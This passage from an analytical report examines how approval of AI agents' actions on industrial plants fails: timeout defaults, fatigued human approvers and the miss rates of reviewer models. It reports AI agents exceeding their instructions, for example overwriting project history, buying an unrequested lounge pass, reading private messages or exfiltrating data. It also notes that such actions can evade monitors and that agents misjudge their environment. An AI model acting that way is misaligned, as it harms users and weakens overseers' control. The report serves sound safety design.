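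The researchers' scoring deducts 10 points for each period a tank is corrupted, 3 for resetting one tank's process, and 12 for resetting the whole system. If one tank stayed corrupted during a five-minute approval, the delay would lose 100 points, far more than an unnecessary reset would.

But Le and Stadler chose those costs themselves, and the 30-second steps come from their replica, not from measurements of real attackers. They also haven't yet taken operational safety into account, although a reset can disrupt the process. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best agent relied on a model of how its attacker behaves, which a real plant wouldn't have. A plant could reasonably let such an agent restart one of several operator screens without asking. That wouldn't be reasonable for the controller of a reactor in the middle of a batch,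 but two and a half minutes is too short to ask anyone, so the plant needs a safe response that engineers have worked out beforehand.

### HiveMQ's three lanes

Some requests will get no answer, however fast the operator works. The timeout default then determines the outcome, so engineers have in effect decided these requests in advance, often without much thought.

HiveMQ (2026), a supplier of industrial data software, launched a platform in September that lets manufacturers run agents on factory data. Its *Set Human Oversight* documentation is unusually explicit about timeouts and sorts an agent's actions into three "autonomy lanes".

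| Lane | What the agent does | If nobody answers | HiveMQ's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Acts without asking | Not applicable | Logging readings, publishing status updates |
| Supervised | Asks a person and waits | Applies the selected timeout default | Adjusting thresholds, changing alert routing |
| Controlled | Acts only after a person approves | Does not act | Stopping a production line, deleting records |

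A new agent doesn't ask for approval until someone configures these lanes. Engineers can then choose what happens if a request times out. "Continue" carries out the action as if a person had approved it, "skip" omits it from the current cycle, and "reject" cancels it. Neither skip nor reject acts on the equipment, but HiveMQ's *Respond to a Feedback Request* explains that only reject records a refusal.

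The agent finds the default for an action by checking for a setting on the action itself, then on its lane, then for the agent as a whole. If it finds none, it uses a fixed built-in default, which is to wait five minutes (300,000 milliseconds) and then continue. The agent-wide setting starts with the same values.

Five minutes is also the operator's average review time at the reactor. Under the queue's assumptions, 37 per cent of reviews take longer than that even if the operator starts immediately. In those cases the agent would open the valve while the operator was still checking, perhaps while phoning the contractor. The log would show that the request timed out, which would leave it unclear who approved it.

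The documentation is not entirely clear about what happens in the stricter lanes when nobody answers. HiveMQ promises on its website that a controlled action never runs without a person's explicit approval. Yet the built-in default is to continue wherever no other setting exists, and the company recommends setting the controlled lane to reject, which should be unnecessary if unanswered requests in that lane were always rejected. The two pages on human oversight also disagree about the supervised lane. According to one, the agent waits for an answer before it acts, while according to the other, it acts immediately and asks only to learn from the reply. Engineers should therefore use equipment that can't hurt anyone to test what happens when a request goes unanswered.

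How soon anyone sees a request also depends on the setup. A pending request appears in a banner on the agent's page, and there is no separate inbox. The platform can send an email or call another system, but only if someone has turned on notifications for that network. An operator who works from the ordinary control screens might never see the banner.

HiveMQ also lets agents learn from timeouts to improve later decisions, for instance from a pattern of requests sent when no operator is available. But if the default is to continue after a timeout, an agent that learns when nobody answers also learns when its requests succeed without review. A plant with that default would do well to exclude timeouts from the data its agents learn from.

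### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Setting every timeout to reject, as many engineers would, can leave a problem unaddressed. In HiveMQ's own example, an agent finds that a production line has failed its quality checks and asks to stop it. The operator can approve the stop, reject it and continue production, or hold it and send a technician first. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running.

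HiveMQ's *Act on Data* classes stopping a production line as "critical", the tier it treats most strictly, and the company says a plant should always require approval for such actions. The rule protects the plant from an agent that stops production for no good reason, but it also keeps a faulty line running while a justified request waits for an answer. If the line makes 600 items an hour and 12 per cent are defective, it will make 12 more defective items during a ten-minute wait and will keep making them after the request is refused. A manufacturer might accept that loss, but it couldn't leave the line running if a broken guard exposed workers to the machinery. The example's settings reasonably rate both approving and rejecting the stop as high-risk.

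Refusing by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. HSE makes a related distinction between passive and active protective actions. Passive actions, such as isolating equipment or removing power, leave the plant safe once they are complete. Active ones, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows the reaction, have to continue for the plant to stay safe. A refusal leaves stable equipment stable, but it lets a reactor that needs more cooling keep moving towards danger.

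Stopping a packaging line is usually safe, but stopping the stirrer in a hot reactor can let heat build up in one place. Engineers therefore have to choose the default for each type of request based on what the equipment will do if nobody touches it. The entries below are examples.

| Request | What happens if nobody acts | Reasonable timeout default |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the feed rate to finish a batch sooner | The batch takes longer | Refuse |
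| Load a new program into a PLC | The old program keeps running | Refuse |
| Stop a packaging line that makes defective goods | Scrap accumulates | Call a second person, then stop the line |
| Open the reactor's cooling valve | The temperature rises towards the trip | Call a second person, then run a tested cooling playbook |
| Stop the reactor's stirrer because its motor is vibrating | The motor may fail | Refuse and sound an alarm |
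| Bypass the 95 °C trip | The trip stays active | Refuse |

The independent trip makes refusal tolerable in the fourth row if everything else fails.

### On-call staff, safe-direction actions and fewer requests

Defenders of human approval can reply that these delays come from poor staffing and design, and that the first remedy is to add a second approver. If that person worked at the same pace and shared the queue, the mean time to a decision at ten requests an hour would fall from 30 minutes to about 6, and only 8 per cent of decisions would take over 15 minutes. HiveMQ recommends notifying someone on call when agents run overnight. But a person at home has to wake up, log in and find out what the plant is doing, which could use up most of the reactor's 15 minutes. A second operator already in the building is the better choice for requests that can't wait half an hour, and on-call staff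 can handle the rest.

To handle unstaffed hours, HiveMQ suggests either running the agent only when people are present or letting it continue without approval after a short timeout. It limits the second option to actions that can tolerate an unapproved run. But elsewhere on the same page, it suggests a short timeout with "continue" for overnight cycles in the controlled lane, which handles the most serious actions, without repeating that condition. Following this advice literally would remove human approval from those actions when the fewest people could notice a mistake.

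A better substitute is to approve certain actions beforehand because they move the equipment towards safety. Engineers could decide that software may open the cooling valve by 10 percentage points, but never close it, if nobody has answered within a set time. At the reactor, the sequence might run as follows:

1. The request appears on the operator's main screen with a sound.
2. After three minutes without an answer, the platform calls a second person on site.
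3. After six minutes, with the reactor at about 88 °C, software checks the criteria and starts the cooling playbook.
4. If that fails, the trip acts at 95 °C, about nine minutes later.

The operator gets the first chance to decide, and if the operator doesn't answer, a tested response follows. But which response is safe depends on the circumstances. On the night in question, the contractor's open permit should block the third step, leaving the plant with only the second person and the trip. Pre-approval also reintroduces automated criteria, so a plant that adopts it no longer has purely human approval.

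The remaining remedy is to send people fewer requests. If software decided four of every ten requests, the operator would face six an hour instead of ten, and the mean time to a decision would drop from 30 minutes to 10. This holds only if the average review still takes five minutes. Tiered approval sends the difficult requests to the operator, so reviews may well take longer. If they averaged eight minutes, the mean time to a decision would be 40 minutes, even at six requests an hour.

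*Queue & AI* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of people who check AI output. AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait across the workflow. It relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the total attention people must give. An agent that solves problems quickly but files three approval requests for each could leave the operator worse off.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk tier, and tracking how long requests wait. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. During an upset at the reactor, the agent that tunes energy use is easy to pause because its requests can wait until morning. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* describes a riskier way to stay within capacity, which is to allow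 the software a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases to people. A plant that did this would get faster answers, but the software would be deciding cases that were previously too uncertain for it to decide.

Earlier warning helps without any of these trade-offs. The 5 to 10 minutes' notice in Borouge's pilots would be enough for one or two reviews at the reactor operator's pace. Many requests have no deadline. A planned reload of controller code can wait for the day shift, and so can most proposals to save energy or adjust a schedule. For those, the difference between five minutes and 3.2 milliseconds doesn't matter in practice, so a plant can choose its approver on other grounds.

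## Which approver catches dangerous requests

The most important of those other grounds is how often each approver misses dangerous requests. The best measurements come from studies of coding agents and simulated office work. Judging a computer command is very different from judging a valve movement, so these studies are a better guide to how people and reviewer models fail than to how often they would fail in a plant.

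### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The largest direct comparison comes from Anthropic, maker of the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a reviewer model decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study, published in August, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

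The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the reviewer model blocked 937 (89 per cent).

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands.

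Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Their skill level is also unclear, because the article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison calls them developers. More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the model blocked, and an approver that refused every command would have scored 100 per cent for catching dangerous ones.

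Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

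### How the reviewer model decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the procedure:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
2. For other actions, the reviewer model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
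3. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and may allow it.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the model to approve something, and the tool output because attackers can hide instructions in it.

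The second look in step 3 reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's March tests, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some work has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

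This design would need changes before it could judge the reactor request. The model uses the user's requests to determine what is authorised, but nobody asked the agent to open the cooling valve. The model also wouldn't receive the temperature, because that reaches the agent as tool output, which the model isn't given. A plant would have to replace the user's messages with standing instructions and send the model readings directly from the sensors.

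### Miss rates from 6 to 81 per cent

The model's 11 per cent miss rate applies only to the clearly dangerous commands in that one study. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. In each, the user's aim was clear, but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions, partly because edits to project files skip the reviewer model. Anthropic has since strengthened the model, partly with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that devised attacks against it.

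| Test of auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in the August study | 11% |
| 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Ambiguous prompts from Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Many requests in a plant would be ambiguous. Whether opening a cooling valve is dangerous, for example, depends on the contractor, the sensors and the stage of the recipe. A plant that relied on the 11 per cent figure for such requests could get much worse results than expected.

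### What a second human check adds

A cautious plant might have the reviewer model check every request and require a person's approval for those it allows. Anthropic reports that the model blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that the model allowed.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
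| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed, or about one extra catch for every 175 dangerous commands. People and the model together would still have missed 110, or 10.4 per cent of all dangerous commands, compared with 11.0 per cent for the model alone.

If the model's mistakes and people's mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands (13.6 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one study in 200. The commands that got past the model also tended to get past people, presumably because they looked more innocent than the others. Engineers who add a second check could therefore underestimate the combined miss rate if they multiply the two separate rates. In this study, the error would have been small (9.5 per cent predicted, 10.4 per cent actual), but only because people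 caught so few dangerous commands. If people had caught 60 per cent of all dangerous commands, multiplying would predict a combined miss rate of 4.4 per cent, and the true figure could be much higher.

The order of the checks matters more. If the plant let a person overrule the model whenever it blocked a request, and people decided as they did in the study, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands. A warning that the model had objected would probably make them check more carefully.

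But warnings are less effective when most of them are false. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that catches 89 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the others will block about five requests in 1,000, four of them harmless. The two rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. An operator who has investigated several false warnings has a reason to approve the next blocked request without checking it.

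### Yan's simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, during which an AI assistant tried to take 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

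| Design | How it worked | Participants | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The participant decided all 18 actions | 34 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | A model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participant | 44 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action | 35 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had assigned some later participants only to standing rules. When those participants were excluded, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was similar, at 25 points.

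This is weak evidence against predefined criteria because most of the rules left the decision to participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the requests back to them during the simulated day, and they usually approved them. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions they covered, but also 11 actions that the tasks required.

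Participants avoided firm rules even where a rule would have blocked no legitimate requests. Every attempt to read private data was overreach, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which requests would come, so deciding case by case may have seemed sensible. Participants in all three designs felt highly in control.

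A plant's engineers would write much narrower criteria than these, so Yan's result is weak evidence about how well their criteria would detect danger. It applies more directly to tiered approval, where sending a request to the operator protects the plant only if the operator refuses dangerous requests.

In the automated review design, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, but they approved 46 per cent. The prompts described each action in plain language without marking it as suspicious, so an explicit warning might have worked better.

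### Why people caught more in Yan's experiment

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of bad requests, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study. The difference may be partly because bad requests were more common in Yan's experiment, where they made up 7 of 18 requests, or 39 per cent. Anthropic's study had one per session, and some sessions had more than 50 prompts.

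Research on people who watch for rare signals supports this explanation. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), observers are less likely to detect a signal when signals are rarer and as the watch gets longer. Psychologists call the decline over time the vigilance decrement.

If rarity is the main cause, people should also do well in other studies with many bad requests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which half of the requests were bad.

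| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 67% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% |

People did much better in all three studies with frequent bad requests, as the explanation predicts. But among those three, they did worst where bad requests were most common, so something else must matter too.

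Whether a human approver catches a dangerous request depends partly on the type of request. Players in Wauters's game missed only 11.7 per cent of obviously destructive commands, but they approved one command with an innocent name 64.7 per cent of the time, even though it sent data to an outside server and the log just above the prompt showed the code that did so. Players also blocked many safe commands. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

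The situations also differed. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and each prompt interrupted it, while Yan's participants only had to supervise and knew that the game contained threats. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent even early on, before a long run of harmless prompts could have dulled their attention. But many may have arrived with the habit of approving, since Anthropic found that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts in everyday use.

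Rarity is therefore probably only part of the explanation. None of these studies varied the share of bad requests while keeping everything else the same, which Hossain and colleagues recommend for future studies. In a control room, dangerous requests would be rare and would interrupt other work, as in Anthropic's study, but a good screen could describe them as plainly as Yan's did.

### When asking more often lets more danger through

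If attention runs out, sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe, even apart from the delays that a queue causes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer who got tired. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, n, and on a capacity, C:

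r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to 50 per cent by the 50th review and a floor of 20 per cent at the 65th.

Approval software is safest when it refers a moderate number of actions to the human reviewer, because it approves dangerous actions itself if it refers too few, and the reviewer gets tired and approves them if it refers too many.

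| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if every action is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan presents this result as the output of a model that assumes reviewers tire, not as a measurement of people. Anthropic's figures support the assumed decline but not the assumption that reviewers start out perfect, since real testers caught only about 17 per cent at first. The 125 actions were also unusually hard to judge, so a plant shouldn't expect the same percentages.

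Under the model, the safest policy is sometimes to refer every request. For example, if the night operator gets two requests and can handle 25, reliability never falls. The argument for letting software decide some requests becomes stronger as the number of requests grows.

### Showing the consequence instead of the command

A better screen may help more than a different number of requests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

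Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They split 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests from an office agent. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but an earlier step filled the file with invoice data the user had said to keep private.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
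|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two screens contained the same information, so the difference between them shows the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the benefit may not be real. People also took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description, and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

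This supports the fuller approval screen for the reactor. But the reactor's expected temperature is only an estimate, whereas office software can trace where a file's contents came from. A wrong estimate could make a harmful action look safe. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could encourage the overreliance their screen is meant to prevent.

### Automation bias

Researchers call this kind of overreliance automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes a definition of it as using automated cues in place of careful checking. The definition distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation didn't report it, from commission errors, in which a person follows incorrect automated advice.

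A reactor operator who relies on the agent to report trouble could make an omission error by overlooking a failing cooling pump because the agent hasn't filed a request. Approving a larger valve opening when the contractor has shut the return line would be a commission error, since an elevation request is in effect a recommendation to act. A governance extension would prevent the commission error if its criteria covered work permits, but it wouldn't prevent the omission error, because it only acts on requests.

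Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation and healthcare, where staff are highly trained, so training alone evidently doesn't remove it. Some experiments closely resemble approving an agent's request. In one study covered by the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected automated advice on keeping aircraft apart.

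Laboratory tasks usually include far more bad advice than a working plant would. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, participants chose targets in a simulated command post. The automated recommendation was wrong in 40 of 200 trials, and participants had been told it wasn't perfectly reliable. An operator whose agent has been right for six months has less reason to check the next request, so such experiments may overestimate how carefully operators would check.

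### What carries over to trained operators

Defenders of human approval can argue that a process operator knows the equipment far better than a paid tester knows an unfamiliar coding project. The operator can also recognise a dangerous valve movement without having to interpret a line of text, and may be on site if something goes wrong.

Some evidence suggests that skill helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers work from a coding agent that sometimes contained a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. Beginners resolved 16.7 per cent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even the advanced group missed more than four in ten. In 79 per cent of missed cases, the programmers rated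 their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, which matters at a reactor with 15 minutes to the trip.

Expertise may protect less when a question has no clear answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 trained analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of an AI agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments. These choices weren't mistakes, since both options were reasonable. But an operator who defers like this to the agent's reason for a borderline request isn't giving the independent view that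 a permit to work requires.

Software can also help trained people find danger without making the decision for them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Microsoft with security analysts who check emails that employees have reported as fraudulent. An AI agent ranked the emails by priority and explained its verdicts. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate. Microsoft sells the agent, and these analysts were looking for threats as their main job, unlike an operator running a reactor. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer model in a plant could help by putting the most doubtful request at the top of the operator's screen and explaining what is wrong with it.

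The tendency to approve requests without looking when nearly all of them are harmless probably applies to industrial agents too, but the 13.6 per cent figure and the model's 89 per cent don't. Auto mode's rules concern deleted data, leaked passwords and shared software, and a model that recognises those dangers may not recognise the danger of a runaway reaction.

A plant can measure its own miss rate by copying Anthropic's method. Engineers would occasionally show operators a dangerous request, such as closing the cooling valve on a hot reactor, after making sure the gateway could never carry it out. They should do this on a simulator or in quiet periods, so the test doesn't distract anyone from a real upset. If operators refused 18 of 20 test requests, the estimated miss rate would be 10 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could be as high as 32 per cent. The reviewer model should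 face the same requests, partly to find out whether it misses the ones that operators miss.

Such tests might also keep operators alert, but perhaps not for long. In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so they are weak evidence that a yearly drill won't be enough.

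Even after its August study, Anthropic recommends that users themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. In March, it had written that auto mode could not simply replace "careful human review" of such changes. This advice is compatible with the testers' poor results if people review a few important decisions more carefully than a stream of small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejected plans were surely unwelcome rather than dangerous, but an operator would probably give more thought to one cooling plan, with its limits and expected effect, than to ten separate valve movements.

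## How criteria, inputs and expiring permissions fail

People get tired and approve requests out of habit. Fixed criteria avoid those failures but have others, and supporters and critics of automated approval disagree about whether these are rarer and easier to contain than human failures, or only larger.

HSE analysed 34 incidents involving ordinary control systems and found that inadequate specification was the main cause of 44 per cent, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning caused another 20 per cent, and operation and maintenance only 15. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE repeated it in *Out of control* (2003) and maintained that the findings still applied. These shares don't show how often control systems fail, but they suggest that a plant should worry most about the criteria its engineers wrote and what has changed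 since.

### A reversible valve and an irreversible reaction

Suppose an engineer labels a reactor's feed valve reversible because it closes in seconds. An agent gets permission to use the valve, opens it too far and closes it again. The extra feed is still in the vessel and will release its heat even with the valve closed. If that heat is 60 MJ and the reactor has 50 kW of spare cooling capacity, removing the heat takes 20 minutes (60,000 kJ ÷ 50 kW = 1,200 seconds).

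Microsoft's draft specification has fields that could help engineers spot this mistake. The description of an action can include the command that undoes it and how long it can be undone. But the rules that assign a privilege ring don't use either field, and the default period is zero seconds, so an action can count as fully reversible even when there is no time to reverse it.

Engineers can test a "reversible" label on a simulator by performing the action, waiting a few minutes, undoing it and checking whether the temperature and composition return to their earlier values. The software should treat an action as irreversible until it passes this test. A human approver may also trust a wrong "reversible" label on the screen, although an operator who has run the reaction knows that feed keeps reacting after the valve closes.

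### Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had a gauge that displayed its level in the control room and triggered alarms at three levels as it filled. An independent switch, set above those levels, was supposed to shut the pipeline valves automatically.

The gauge stuck at 3:05 am, so its reading never reached the alarm levels. The switch didn't work either. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and shortly after 6 am the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days.

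The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by HSE and the Environment Agency, reports that both protections were already unreliable. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers didn't fit it, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. The switch was often inoperative, and each device's unreliability made the depot more dependent on the other.

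No AI agent was involved, but a governance extension using that gauge would have approved more filling all night, because the readings met every criterion on the tank's level. A person approving requests from the control room would probably have done the same, because the supervisors relied on the same gauge and its alarms. Tanker drivers and members of the public, who were looking at the depot itself, noticed the vapour. A human approver can check a sensor independently only if they have another source of information.

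Software can test whether a reading makes sense. Until shortly before the explosion, the pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, enough to fill about 9 per cent of the 6,000-cubic-metre tank. A level reading that didn't change for ten minutes should have raised suspicion, unless road tankers were drawing petrol at the same rate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauging system could raise an alarm when a tank's level didn't move as intended, but that staff had apparently not set this up correctly for Tank 912. The COMAH Competent Authority describes a similar alarm as a feature of later versions. For elevation requests, a reading that fails such a test should count as unknown and put the request on hold.

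A correct reading can also become wrong on its way to the criteria. When Wang, Liu and colleagues ran tests with design software, the tool recorded that 18 modified brackets had lost their required mounting interface. But the code connecting the tool to the rules always reported a match, so all 18 changes entered the official design. In one, the centre of a hole was at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long. An audit script then passed 17 of the 18 changes. After the researchers corrected the connecting code, the rules rejected all 18 in a replay. Engineers should therefore use values they know are bad to test the whole route from sensor to decision, not just the rule at the end.

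### Requests based on a false premise

An agent can also be wrong about its own situation. In its September 2026 assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence about their actual environment.

An agent might mistake a plant's live reactor for a simulator, or assume that a valve has opened because it sent the command. Criteria that rely on the agent's description will then be checked against false information. For example, a rule that allows large valve movements on a simulator is dangerous if it relies on the agent to say whether it is using one. The gateway should supply that information because it controls the connection to the equipment, and valve positions should come from the plant.

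An operator who checks only whether the proposed action follows from the agent's explanation can make the same mistake. But the operator usually knows which reactor is live and can ask a colleague to look at the valve.

### Two safe requests and 35 kW too much heat

In steady operation, the reactor releases 450 kW of heat and its cooling system can remove up to 500 kW. One agent asks to raise the feed by 10 per cent to increase production, and another asks to cut the coolant by 8 per cent to save energy. For simplicity, assume that heat release changes in proportion to the feed and cooling capacity in proportion to the coolant.

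| Change | Heat released | Heat the reactor can shed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 kW | 500 kW | 50 kW to spare |
| Feed up 10% | 495 kW | 500 kW | 5 kW to spare |
| Coolant down 8% | 450 kW | 460 kW | 10 kW to spare |
| Both | 495 kW | 460 kW | 35 kW too much |

Each request passes when checked on its own, but together they heat the reactor. If the reactor held two tonnes of material with the same specific heat as water, its temperature would rise by about 0.25 °C a minute, or 15 °C in an hour, and it would rise faster as the reaction sped up.

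The software has to count every permission in force as if the agent had already used it. Checking live readings before each decision isn't enough, because if the first agent has permission to raise the feed but hasn't done so yet, the reactor is still releasing 450 kW when the second agent asks. The feed request takes up 45 of the 50 kW of spare cooling and the coolant request needs 40, so the software should refuse whichever comes second. It must also decide requests for the same reactor one at a time, or it could approve two simultaneous requests that rely on the same spare cooling.

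Tallam's proposal to take an agent's session into account wouldn't be enough here, even if the software judged each agent's whole plan before its first action. The two agents may be working in separate sessions, so the record of spare cooling has to be kept per reactor rather than per session.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched off the checks on plans and combined actions in a test, all six hazardous cases they had written for those checks got through.

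Human approvers share this weakness, as Piper Alpha's two permits showed. At Buncefield, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Software is better at adding up permissions if someone has identified the quantity they share.

### Approvals that go stale

The Buncefield flow rates also show how an approval can become unsafe before it expires. Suppose a tank has room for 1,100 cubic metres and an approver allows 90 minutes of filling. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank receives 825 cubic metres and has space left. If the flow rises to 900 as filling begins, the tank overflows after 73 minutes, while the permission is still valid.

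As with a capability lease, the defence against outdated approvals is to recheck the conditions behind them at every command. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran 200 trials in which the official design changed between the check and the attempt to update it, and their software stopped all 200 updates. The software checks whether the design has changed before it checks whether the permission is still valid, so it stops an update based on an outdated design even if the permission is valid.

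Human approvals go stale in the same way, although an operator may notice a change that nobody thought to monitor.

### Permissions that run out halfway

Short permissions reduce the risk that an approval outlasts the conditions that justified it, but they can expire partway through a job. Suppose an agent has five minutes to switch a reactor from one cooling circuit to another. It closes the first circuit's valve, but its permission expires before it can open the second, leaving the reactor with almost no cooling.

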